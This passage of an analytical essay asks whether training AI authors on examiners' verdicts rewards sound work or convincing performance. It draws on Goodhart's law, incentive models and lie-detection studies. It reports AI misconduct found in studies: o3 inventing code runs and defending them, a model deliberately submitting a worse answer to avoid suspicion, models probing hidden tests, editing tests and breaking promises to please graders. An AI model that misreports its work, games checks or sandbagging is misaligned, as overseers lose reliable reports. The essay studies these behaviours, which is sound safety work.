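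These averages could also hide a larger effect on weak papers, especially borderline ones, where score changes mattered most at ICLR. If a rebuttal system helps sound and unsound papers equally, it will cause some false passes and prevent some false fails. Researchers could estimate how many of each by pairing papers that have known errors with corrected versions, having reviewers read replies from either a person or the system, and counting how often each version passed.

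Han and colleagues also simulated a three-round discussion, the closest either study came to live questioning. They used the AI judge's written assessment of each reply as the criticism for the next round. The simpler systems stopped improving after the first round, while the full system's scores kept rising. The researchers interpret this as better handling of follow-up questions, and they may be right. But the judge had no ground truth about whether the paper was sound, so the scores might also have risen because the system was persuading the judge to drop valid objections.

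### Defending actions that never happened

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported on conversations with a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that resemble a failed oral defense. The model said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned this, it often defended the claim with more detail, in one case saying it had run the code on its own laptop and copied the results over.

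Training may have contributed. A model rewarded for correct final answers can gain by guessing confidently when it can't do the work, and a reward for answers that people like can favor a detailed account over an admission that it couldn't do the work. Transluce also pointed out that o3 could not see its earlier private reasoning when it answered a later question, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it may have made up a plausible story.

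o3 may also have been imitating people. It told one user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The claim probably wouldn't please users, since most would prefer the faster reading, but a human given the same task could truthfully have said it. If imitation is the cause, the model would invent actions even without a reward for convincing an examiner.

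Whatever the cause, the author's account would mislead an examiner who relied on it. A record of the commands the model ran would settle many of these questions, just as the DTC's records could have shown that Madoff's trades did not exist. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. An examiner could use such a report to decide where to start asking questions. But if the examiner's approval also determined the reward for the report, the model might learn to confess only to harmless things.

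*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects evidence on several newer models. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. METR, an evaluation organization, detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

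Some of this behavior is also hard to see in what a model writes. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. These examples show newer models taking account of whoever checks their work, but not whether they invent past actions when questioned, as o3 did.

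### Do models learn to side with their grader?

A model that does what its grader rewards could be pursuing a high score or trying to do what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both motives lead to the same actions. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers. For one copy, the documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents never described how a model behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

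Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though keeping the promise meant failing a programming task. The researchers repeated this with versions of o3 saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
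|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's preferences made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In one late transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would only run tests, described its plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

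The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as when it believed the grader wanted completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect, making the model keep its promise 91% of the time. An author like this might do sound work for an examiner it expected to recognize it, but try to pass questioning without sound work if it expected to fool the examiner. A good record with one examiner would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with another.

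The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four saved versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices when the other three conflicted with each other changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

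Models that had learned to cheat showed the tendency more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style preference, the ordinary model shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 points, and the cheating version by 86. In a similar experiment on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

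The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Such side effects make the exact percentages less reliable, but they don't easily explain why the gap was so much larger late in training.

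### How close is this to training on oral defenses?

Each of these studies has some of the ingredients of an author trained on live questioning, but none combines them.

| Study | What shaped the author | Follow-up questions | Check on soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Models of human approval, or two simple tests | None | Known correct answers |
| He and colleagues | An earlier copy of the author | None | None |
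| Han and colleagues | Replies that preceded higher review scores | Three simulated rounds, only in testing | None |
| Transluce | OpenAI's training of o3 | Yes, only in testing | Whether the claimed actions were possible |
| Højmark and colleagues | Automated graders during o3's training | None | Promises kept and reports falsified |

Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so their study provides the best evidence that rewarding approval can increase false passes. Live questioning could make this problem worse or better, because each follow-up gives the author another chance to persuade the examiner and the examiner another chance to find a contradiction. Unlike a human candidate who relies on stock answers, an AI author can compose a new answer to every question, but the answers still have to agree with one another and with the artifact.

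If keeping a false story consistent is harder for a model than doing the work properly, training on long defenses could favor sound work. If it is easier, the same training could teach the model to withstand questioning without doing sound work. Which is harder probably depends on the task. Explaining a short program consistently may be no easier than writing it correctly, but a model that can't run an experiment can still describe one.

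A direct test would be to train three copies of the same model on problems with known answers. The first would be rewarded based on an examiner's verdict without questioning, the second based on a verdict after live follow-up questions, and the third based only on whether its answer was correct. New examiners would then question and judge all three without knowing which copy was which. The researchers would need to report how often each copy was right and how often its wrong answers passed, because a higher pass rate could come from either better work or a more convincing defense.

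## When does optimizing for a pass stop it being evidence of sound work?

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes this remark as the source of Goodhart's law. In oral defenses, the regularity is that authors with sound work pass more often than authors without it. Anyone trying to produce more passes puts pressure on this regularity, whether a candidate who rehearses, a supervisor who picks the examiners, or a developer who trains a model on verdicts. How much of the regularity survives depends on the methods they use.

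### Selecting authors and coaching them

An employer who hires only people who pass an interview is *selecting* among applicants without changing them, whereas coaching changes the applicants.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a bird experiment that separates passing a test from having the quality it tests for. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a meter long, which attract females. The biologist Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more, though they held their territories no longer than the trimmed males did. If a long natural tail is a sign of health, a female who chooses the longest tail among untouched males gets a healthier mate on average, but among the altered males she would mostly be choosing those with added feathers.

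AI developers can both select models and change them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives an example of selection in which a customer gives the next job to whichever copy of a model completed the last one. Reinforcement learning selects among attempts in a similar way, but it also changes the model that produces them.

An invented model with simple numbers shows how much this matters. Every author has a soundness *S* and a performance *P*, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The examiner sees only the total, *S* + *P*, and passes anyone who scores above 2. About 7.9% of authors pass, with an average score of 2.64. Soundness and performance vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, and the average soundness of those who pass is 1.32. Coaching then changes *P* and leaves *S* alone:

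| Situation | Pass mark | Authors who pass | Average soundness of those who pass | Share of those who pass whose soundness is below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 2 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 4% |
| Coaching adds 2 to everyone's *P* | 2 | 50% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Coaching adds 2 to everyone's *P* | 4 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 4% |
| Coaching raises the spread of *P* to 3 | 2 | 26% | 0.39 | 34% |
| Coaching raises the spread of *P* to 3 | 4.47 | 7.9% | 0.59 | 27% |

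If coaching helps everyone equally, the examiner can correct for it by raising the pass mark from 2 to 4. The authors still rank in the same order, so the same people pass as before.

Unequal coaching changes how authors rank. When the standard deviation of *P* is 3, performance accounts for nine tenths of the variation in scores and soundness for one tenth. The top 7.9% then score 5.90 on average, but only a tenth of that is soundness. The examiner can't fix this while passing the same share of authors. To bring the average soundness of those who pass back to 1.32, the examiner would have to raise the pass mark to about 12.5, which roughly one author in 25,000 would reach.

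Even without coaching, the scores of those who pass are on average twice as high as their soundness. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this *regressional*, one of their four kinds of Goodhart effect. *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because an examiner who knows how much of the score is noise can discount it. Here the right discount is a half. After the unequal coaching it is nine tenths, so an examiner who still discounted by half would badly overrate the authors.

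The assumption that *S* and *P* are independent also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without it. Candidates have limited time, so those who rehearse most may have done the least work. If *P* has a standard deviation of 3 and its correlation with *S* is below −1/3, candidates who pass are less sound on average than those who fail.

### When a stricter pass mark backfires

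The model above gives a mild result because normal distributions produce few extreme values. Suppose instead that one author in a thousand has found a trick that adds 10 points to the score, such as a phrase that an AI examiner always accepts. The other authors score as they did without coaching.

With a pass mark of 2, the trick hardly matters, and the average soundness of those who pass is 1.30. With a mark of 4, the average rises to 1.55. At 6, however, nearly everyone who passes is using the trick, and the average falls to 0.04, about what the examiner would get by choosing authors at random.

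El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If large errors are common enough (a *long-tailed* distribution), pushing the measure higher can stop helping or do harm. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. The trick in the example is useless to the examiner, and it would be harmful if authors who had it also stopped checking their work.

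In RLHF, developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, hoping to stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that if those mistakes have a heavy tail, a model can earn an extremely high reward while staying close to the original and doing no better at the real task.

This is a bigger problem for AI authors than for human ones. A doctoral candidate has one defense and perhaps a few mock defenses, and will probably never find a trick that turns up once in a thousand attempts. A training run may include many thousands of attempts and would reinforce the trick as soon as it appeared. The examiner may also get little warning, because stricter marking works well until it suddenly fails. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure *extremal*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental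 Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes another kind they identify, *adversarial*, in which someone deliberately games the measure. An author who studies the examiner can look for the trick on purpose, and may find it even if ordinary candidates rarely do.

### What each point of score costs

Authors choose how to divide their time between the work and the defense, depending on what they gain from an hour spent on each. The discussion so far has left out this choice and treated coaching as something that happens to them.

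Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study this choice mathematically. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. An evaluator sees results such as test marks, but not the effort, and decides how to combine the results into a score. They object to treating every attempt to raise the score as gaming. A job applicant can prepare for an interview by learning things the job requires or by memorizing answers found online, and the evaluator wants to encourage the learning.

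One of their examples is a student with a test and homework. Studying improves both marks, cheating improves only the test, and looking up answers improves only the homework. They leave the amounts open, so these are invented:

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Looking up homework answers | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2, so the student cheats. If the test and a second mark count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average, while an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. The student now studies, although each shortcut is still the fastest way to raise the mark it targets.

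Now suppose studying is slower and adds only 1 point to each mark. Half an hour of each shortcut adds 1.5 points to both marks, so the student can do better by not studying, however the teacher weights the marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if people can improve their results by shifting effort from the desired activities to others, no scoring rule that rewards better results will get them to do what the evaluator wants. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the results is enough.

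The candidate who averaged two dry months of river readings faced a similar choice. Sampling in the wet season would have taken months, while preparing an answer about the dry season took perhaps an afternoon. If the examiner asks only that one predictable question, rehearsal gets the candidate through with far less work. But wet-season readings would have helped with every question about the annual average, including ones the candidate hadn't thought of, so sampling becomes more worthwhile as the examiner asks more of those questions.

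Many defenses end in a pass or fail, so an author has little reason to do more once a pass is likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always want a higher score, whereas *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. Sound work tends to be useful only in large pieces, since half a wet season of readings may be no use. An author who needs only a slightly better defense to pass may therefore rehearse, even if sound work would give a better return over a longer period.

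### Should examiners announce their questions?

Rehearsing is easier when the author knows the questions. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that whether to keep the questions secret depends on how hard the material is to learn. Lazear compares the problem with catching speeding drivers. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk of being caught is small and speed everywhere.

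An examination with ten topics works the same way. In this invented example, the examiner has time to test two, and a student gains 10 points for each tested topic they can answer. If the student doesn't know which two will be tested, each topic has a one in five chance of coming up, so learning one is worth 2 points on average.

| Effort of learning one topic, in points | Topics learned if the examiner announces the two | Topics learned if the two are secret |
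|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Keeping the topics secret is much better when students find the material easy, but when they find it hard, announcing the topics at least gets them to learn two. An earlier version of Lazear's paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for more advanced students. It also finds secrecy better when police are plentiful or when fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding. The equivalent for an examiner is asking many questions or penalizing bad answers heavily.

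Applying this to oral defenses requires adding the option to bluff. Keeping the questions secret makes a stock answer less valuable, just as it does learning a single topic, because each helps with only one topic. Secrecy doesn't reduce the value of a confident manner or a talent for changing the subject, which work on any topic. An author who can't do the work may therefore respond to secret questions by getting better at bluffing in general.

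A marking scheme is also hard to keep secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can often infer a rule by watching the decisions it produces, which gives insiders an advantage over outsiders. An AI author that receives thousands of verdicts in training is well placed to learn the examiner's habits, even if it never sees the scheme.

### How training spreads a habit

A model in training doesn't have to count its hours as a student does. What matters instead is how quickly training makes a habit more common. Soubki and colleagues derive a formula for this and find that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait. For any trait of a model's answers, such as sounding confident:

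change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with *w*

Here *w* is the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if training boosts answers with the trait more than answers without it.

Suppose 40 out of 100 practice defenses are confident and 60 are hesitant. The examiner passes 70% of the confident ones and 50% of the hesitant ones, so 28 confident and 30 hesitant defenses pass. If the next round has the same mix as the defenses that passed, 48% will be confident, up from 40%. After ten such rounds, about 95% will be. The calculation is the same whether confident defenses pass more often because the work behind them is better or because the examiner likes confidence.

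A model can learn to pass without working out the answers, even when its reward depends only on getting them right. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D," and the reward did not depend on whether the model followed it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Copying the hint was presumably easier to learn than doing the arithmetic, and it earned the reward often enough.

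The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar approach to predict which habits will spread during reinforcement learning. Its formula for how much one batch of training strengthens a habit is:

gain = constant × share of attempts with the habit × their average advantage

An attempt's advantage is how far its reward is above its group's average, adjusted for how much rewards vary. In an invented example, a model smoothly glosses over gaps in 20% of its attempts, with an average advantage of 0.5. It recalculates its figures before answering in only 2%, with an average advantage of 1. Each habit's gain per batch is proportional to its frequency times its average advantage, which is 0.10 for glossing over gaps and 0.02 for recalculating. Recalculating is the better habit, but it spreads five times more slowly at first because the model rarely tries it. It may catch up in a long training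 run, since glossing over gaps loses its advantage once most attempts do it.

It is easy to train a habit into an AI author if the model already shows it often and the examiner rewards it well. The human text that models learn from contains many confident explanations, and probably far fewer examples of someone rechecking a table.

### Would more varied questioning help?

A developer who worries about stock answers might train the model on defenses with varied subjects and questions. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy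 is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that.

If 10,000 practice defenses are all about river pollution, a stock answer on dry-season sampling has up to 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread equally across 100 subjects, it has up to 100. Working out what the examiner wants to hear is useful in all 10,000 either way, but so is checking one's calculations, so variety gives both an edge over narrow tricks.

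*Physics of RL*, a blog post, works through a simplified version of this competition. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the task, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In simulations with enough environments, reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at the start, though the rarer it was, the more environments it took.

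That result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skill. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at the task itself does nothing to improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Another thought that context-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find.

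The commenters' objections seem right to me as a matter of logic, and they apply directly to oral defenses.

 Variety weakens narrow tricks, but it doesn't settle which general skill replaces them.

When a pass stops being evidence of sound work probably depends on what varies between defenses. If the subjects change but the examiner doesn't, the examiner's weaknesses are the only constant, and exploiting them is as general a skill as any. Using many examiners makes it less useful to exploit a weakness that only one of them has, but it doesn't help with weaknesses they share, such as the tendency of AI reviewers to mark down cautious writing.

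A model that has learned to please examiners might still do sound work when it doesn't expect to fool them. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward-hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. In Meinke's example, a model could write code just to pass the tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

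Reward-seeking may not grow in every training run either. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. The blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

Good habits can also spread beyond the tasks used to train them. Researchers at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and reward-hacking. It also improved on subjects and grading setups that were not in the training. If honesty carries over this well, rewarding an author model for admitting mistakes in varied defenses could teach it to admit them elsewhere.

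### When an AI author would learn to perform

Whether training favors sound work or performance depends partly on how good the author already is. Let *s* be the share of its work that is sound, *g* the share of sound work that passes, and *f* the share of unsound work that passes. Then:

pass rate = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Raising *s* by one percentage point adds *g* − *f* points to the pass rate. Raising *f* by one point adds 1 − *s*. If the examiner passes all sound work and 40% of unsound work, the gains are:

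| Share of work that is sound | Gain in pass rate if 10 points more of the work is sound | Gain in pass rate if 10 points more of the unsound work passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 9 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 6 points | 1 point |

An author that already gets most problems right gains little from a performative defense, because it has few failures to cover up. It gains more on problems it can rarely solve, where such a defense is probably also easier to learn. Developers should therefore be most suspicious of passes on the hardest problems, where the work may also be hardest for them to check.

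An examiner can make a pass weaker evidence of sound work by passing unsound work or by failing sound work. If *f* rises to 90%, raising the share of sound work by 10 points adds only 1 point to the pass rate. If the examiner instead fails 30% of sound work, perhaps because the author was honest about its limits, the gain drops from 6 points to 3.

Early habits may also reinforce themselves. An author that first learns to get unsound work past the examiner raises *f*, which makes sound work less rewarding, while one that first learns to do sound work raises *s*, which leaves less to gain from a performative defense. Two copies of the same model could end up behaving quite differently if one started on problems it could solve and the other on problems it couldn't.

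An AI author would probably learn to write better programs if it could usually write correct ones already and the examiner ran them on thorough tests. If it had to defend experiments it couldn't run, and the examiner saw only its answers, it would probably learn to describe experiments convincingly. A realistic training run would contain both, and it is hard to predict which habit would carry over to the other kind of task.

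## Do unexpected questions expose a rehearsed defense?

An author who fabricates an experiment can prepare for obvious questions about its purpose and results, but may struggle if an examiner asks where the equipment stood. CREST, a British research center on security threats, recommends unexpected questions like this in a guide for investigators, because preparation helps liars only if they anticipate the questions.

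Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested unexpected questions on pairs of people who all said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs had, while others were pretending. Every pair had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. The interviewer started with predictable questions, such as what the two had done in the restaurant, then asked where the nearest diners had sat and who had finished eating first. Each person also had to sketch the layout of the room.

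The researchers then tried to tell liars from truth tellers by how well partners' answers matched. This worked no better than chance for the predictable questions, but for the unexpected ones it classified up to 80% of the pairs correctly, because liars' drawings and answers about the room matched less closely than truth tellers' did. To prepare for a sketch, two liars would have to agree on the whole room, which is harder than agreeing on what they ate.

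Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, in a later article also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, explain that a drawing can reveal more than a description because anyone who draws a desk has to put it somewhere, while a speaker can mention it without saying where it was. In one experiment, 31 people collected a device from an agent and later described and drew the place where this happened. Of the 15 who told the truth, 8 mentioned the agent and 12 drew the agent. Of the 16 who lied about the location, 2 mentioned the agent and 2 drew the agent. An examiner could similarly ask an author to draw how the data got from the instrument to the final table.

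### Can the examiner tell during the interview?

The 80% came from comparing answers after the interviews, but an examiner usually has to decide straight away. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether interviewers could detect lies on the spot. They had 60 students fetch boxes from a remote building, while another 60 spent five minutes preparing to pretend that they had. Ten doctoral students then interviewed 12 people each. Every interview began with five general questions. The last five were either more general questions, questions about how they had planned the task, or questions about space and time, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers and gave their own verdicts.

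| Last five questions | Liars whom interviewers believed | Truth tellers whom interviewers believed | Interviewers' correct verdicts | Readers' correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | 75% | 48% | 52% |
| Planning | 60% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Space and time | 45% | 75% | 65% | 68% |

The interviewers' overall accuracy was not significantly better than guessing with any type of question, but the study had only 40 interviews of each type and could have missed a real improvement. With questions about space and time, interviewers believed 9 of 20 liars instead of 16 of 20. An examiner worried about false passes would want that reduction, but it could be due to chance.

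The readers did clearly better than chance when the questions were about space and time. They couldn't see the speakers, so eye contact and nervous gestures couldn't mislead them. This is a reason to have a second person judge a defense from the transcript, as the separate AI grader did at Bar-Ilan.

Unexpected questions are supposed to be harder for liars but not for truth tellers, who can answer from memory. In this experiment, the questions made the interview harder for both groups by about the same amount. An examiner who treats hesitation over a surprising question as a bad sign could therefore fail honest authors.

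In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found that unexpected questions gave observers no benefit in judging whether children had experienced an event. They interviewed 92 children aged 10 to 12 about an event, such as squeezing a finger, that half of the children had never experienced. Some children got predictable questions, and others got unexpected ones, such as what they had in their pockets at the time. Adults who watched interviews with unexpected questions judged 58.7% of the children correctly, compared with 56.5% for those who watched interviews with predictable ones.

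The adults could still have noticed that the lying children answered more of the six odd questions, 5.43 on average compared with 4.91 for the truthful children. A truthful child could admit to not remembering, while the liars apparently felt they had to say something. An examiner who gives credit for every answered question would therefore reward the liars.

### Questions about plans

Design reviews and research proposals often concern work that the author hasn't done yet, so even an honest author has no memory of it. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019), half of the participants planned to install a virus on a university computer and had a cover story that they were there to make a presentation. The others really planned to make one. A researcher posing as a service desk employee stopped them at the computer and asked five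 questions about what they intended to do, then five less expected ones about how they had planned the presentation.

The liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than the truth tellers', even on the unexpected questions. If anything, the liars gave slightly more detail. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that liars can match truth tellers more easily when neither group has experienced the event. They also note that some participants found it hard to plan a school trip, the subject of the presentation, so familiarity with the topic may have mattered more than honesty.

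Earlier results had been more encouraging. Bogaard and colleagues cite an experiment by Lancaster and colleagues on past events, in which liars gave less visual and spatial detail when the questions became unexpected. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) tested three kinds of unexpected question about a future trip. According to Bogaard and colleagues, liars in that study gave less detail than truth tellers about transport, but not about planning or the main event.

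### The dispute over the averages

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of three related interview techniques: asking unexpected questions, making the interview more mentally demanding, and encouraging people to say more. On average, these techniques led to correct classifications 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (*A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, 2018) objected that this average mixed people's verdicts with statistical classifications of coded answers. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, when they separated the two, accuracy was 78% for the statistical classifications and 62% for people. Levine and colleagues also argued that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which made the new techniques look better. Vrij and colleagues (*A re-analysis that supports our main results*,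 2017) replied that both sides had found a modest improvement.

People's accuracy at detecting lies is the more relevant figure for most oral defenses. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, estimate it at 60%, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The interval around the corrected figure runs from 49% to 61%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

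Observers who knew which signs to look for scored 76%, against 52% for those who did not. Training examiners might therefore help, but it might prevent more false fails than false passes. In an experiment with 246 people, *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found that those with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs of lying were slightly better at recognizing true statements, but not at recognizing lies.

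Computers have done better on the narrower problem of detecting a false identity. Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, gave 30 students five minutes to memorize a false identity, while another 30 answered as themselves. Machine learning separated the two groups with 98% accuracy using response times and errors. But an honest author may need more time to answer a hard question about a paper than to recall their own identity. An AI author's delay might only mean that the computer was busy.

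### Honest authors with flawed work

The liars in these experiments knew they were lying, and the same techniques would not reveal an honest mistake. The researcher whose spreadsheet lost a column could truthfully sketch the laboratory and describe a failed first attempt, and a colleague questioned in another room would give the same account.

Some of the techniques could count against careful authors. The later *Outsmarting the Liars* article describes a method for detecting lies about opinions, in which an interviewer asks people to argue for their stated view and then against it. Truth tellers spoke longer for their view than against it, while liars' two answers were about equally long. Classifying people by this difference correctly identified 75% of the truth tellers and 78% of the liars. But a scientist who has thought hard about a study's weaknesses might have as much to say against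 it as for it, and would then look like a liar.

Unexpected questions about events therefore work better on authors like Madoff, or like o3 when it claimed to have run code on a laptop. To find a mistake the author doesn't know about, the examiner has to ask about the work itself and be able to tell whether the answer is right.

### Asking about random parts

Suppose an artifact has 200 parts, such as the functions in a program or the figures in a set of accounts, and 10 of them are flawed. The examiner picks 20 at random and checks them thoroughly. To miss every flaw, all 10 flawed parts must be among the 180 that the examiner didn't pick:

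chance of missing every flaw = 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

If only one part is flawed, the chance of missing it is 180/200, or 90%. Asking more questions helps much more when there are many flaws:

| Parts checked | Chance of missing every flaw if 10 parts are flawed | Chance of missing the flaw if 1 part is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 34% | 90% |
| 50 | 5% | 75% |
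| 100 | 0.1% | 50% |

These figures assume that the examiner recognizes every flaw in the parts they check. If they recognize only half, the chance that they find none of the 10 flaws with 20 questions rises from 34% to about 60%.

Random sampling works the same way whether the author is lying or mistaken, and the author can't use charm or a well-chosen slide to steer which parts are questioned. But it wastes questions on parts that are obviously fine, so an examiner or opponent who knows where mistakes are likely may find them faster. Sampling is best for showing that flaws are not widespread, since it can easily miss a single fatal one.

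The author also has to commit to the artifact before the examiner draws the questions. For example, an AI author might claim to have made 200 measurements when it has made none. If the examiner asks for 20 and the author can produce them afterwards, it only has to invent those 20 and can take care over each one. If it had to hand over the full set first, it would have to invent all 200, and the examiner could ask about any of them. An author who wants to keep the file private for now can instead hand over a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible, so the examiner can later check that the file hasn't changed.

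The draw must also be hard to predict. Generating a random number in code is better than asking a language model to choose at random, since the voice agent at New York University kept picking the same case. Commitment only stops the author from changing the story. Someone could invent all 200 measurements before handing them over, so the examiner still needs to repeat some of them or compare them with an outside record.

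### Flaws between the parts

Some flaws lie in how parts connect. One function in a program might correctly return a distance in meters and pass it to another that correctly processes distances in feet. An examiner who checks every function separately will find nothing wrong.

Sampling pairs of parts would help only a little, because 200 parts make 19,900 pairs. If exactly one pair is incompatible, 20 randomly chosen pairs have a 0.1% chance of including it. Choosing 20 parts and comparing each with the other 19 is better, because it covers 190 pairs and raises the chance to about 1%, but it takes more work.

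An examiner can do much better than picking any two parts of the artifact by choosing one of its conclusions at random and tracing it back through every calculation to the original data. In the river thesis, this would lead from the annual average to the July and August readings within a few steps. If a thesis has only five main conclusions, the examiner may have time to trace all of them.

### Follow-up questions and requests for changes

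The order of questions matters when the examiner already has some evidence. In police interviews, the *strategic use of evidence* means asking about a topic before revealing what the police know. An interviewer who has pictures of a suspect's car first asks what the suspect did on Sunday afternoon, then asks whether anyone drove the car, and then mentions the pictures. In an experiment described in the later *Outsmarting the Liars* article, interviewers trained in this method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers.

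Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, find more support for this method than for unexpected questions and the techniques usually studied with them. Across eight studies, liars and truth tellers differed by about one standard deviation in how well their statements fitted the evidence. They caution that researchers designed these experiments to give interviewers useful evidence, and that a few laboratories did most of the research.

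The examiner in the river example could use the method by asking which months the annual average covers, without mentioning the table. A candidate trying to hide the problem might say "the whole year", which the table contradicts. An honest candidate would say "July and August" and might notice the mistake while answering. If the examiner first pointed out that the table had only two months, the candidate could give a prepared excuse.

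Examiners who don't have evidence can ask the author to supply some. *Verbal Lie Detection* also covers research in which interviewers asked people to include details an investigator could check, such as named witnesses or receipts. Truth tellers gave more of these details than liars, and the difference was larger when the interviewer explicitly asked for them. An examiner could ask an AI author for the log of an experiment, preferably a log the AI could not edit.

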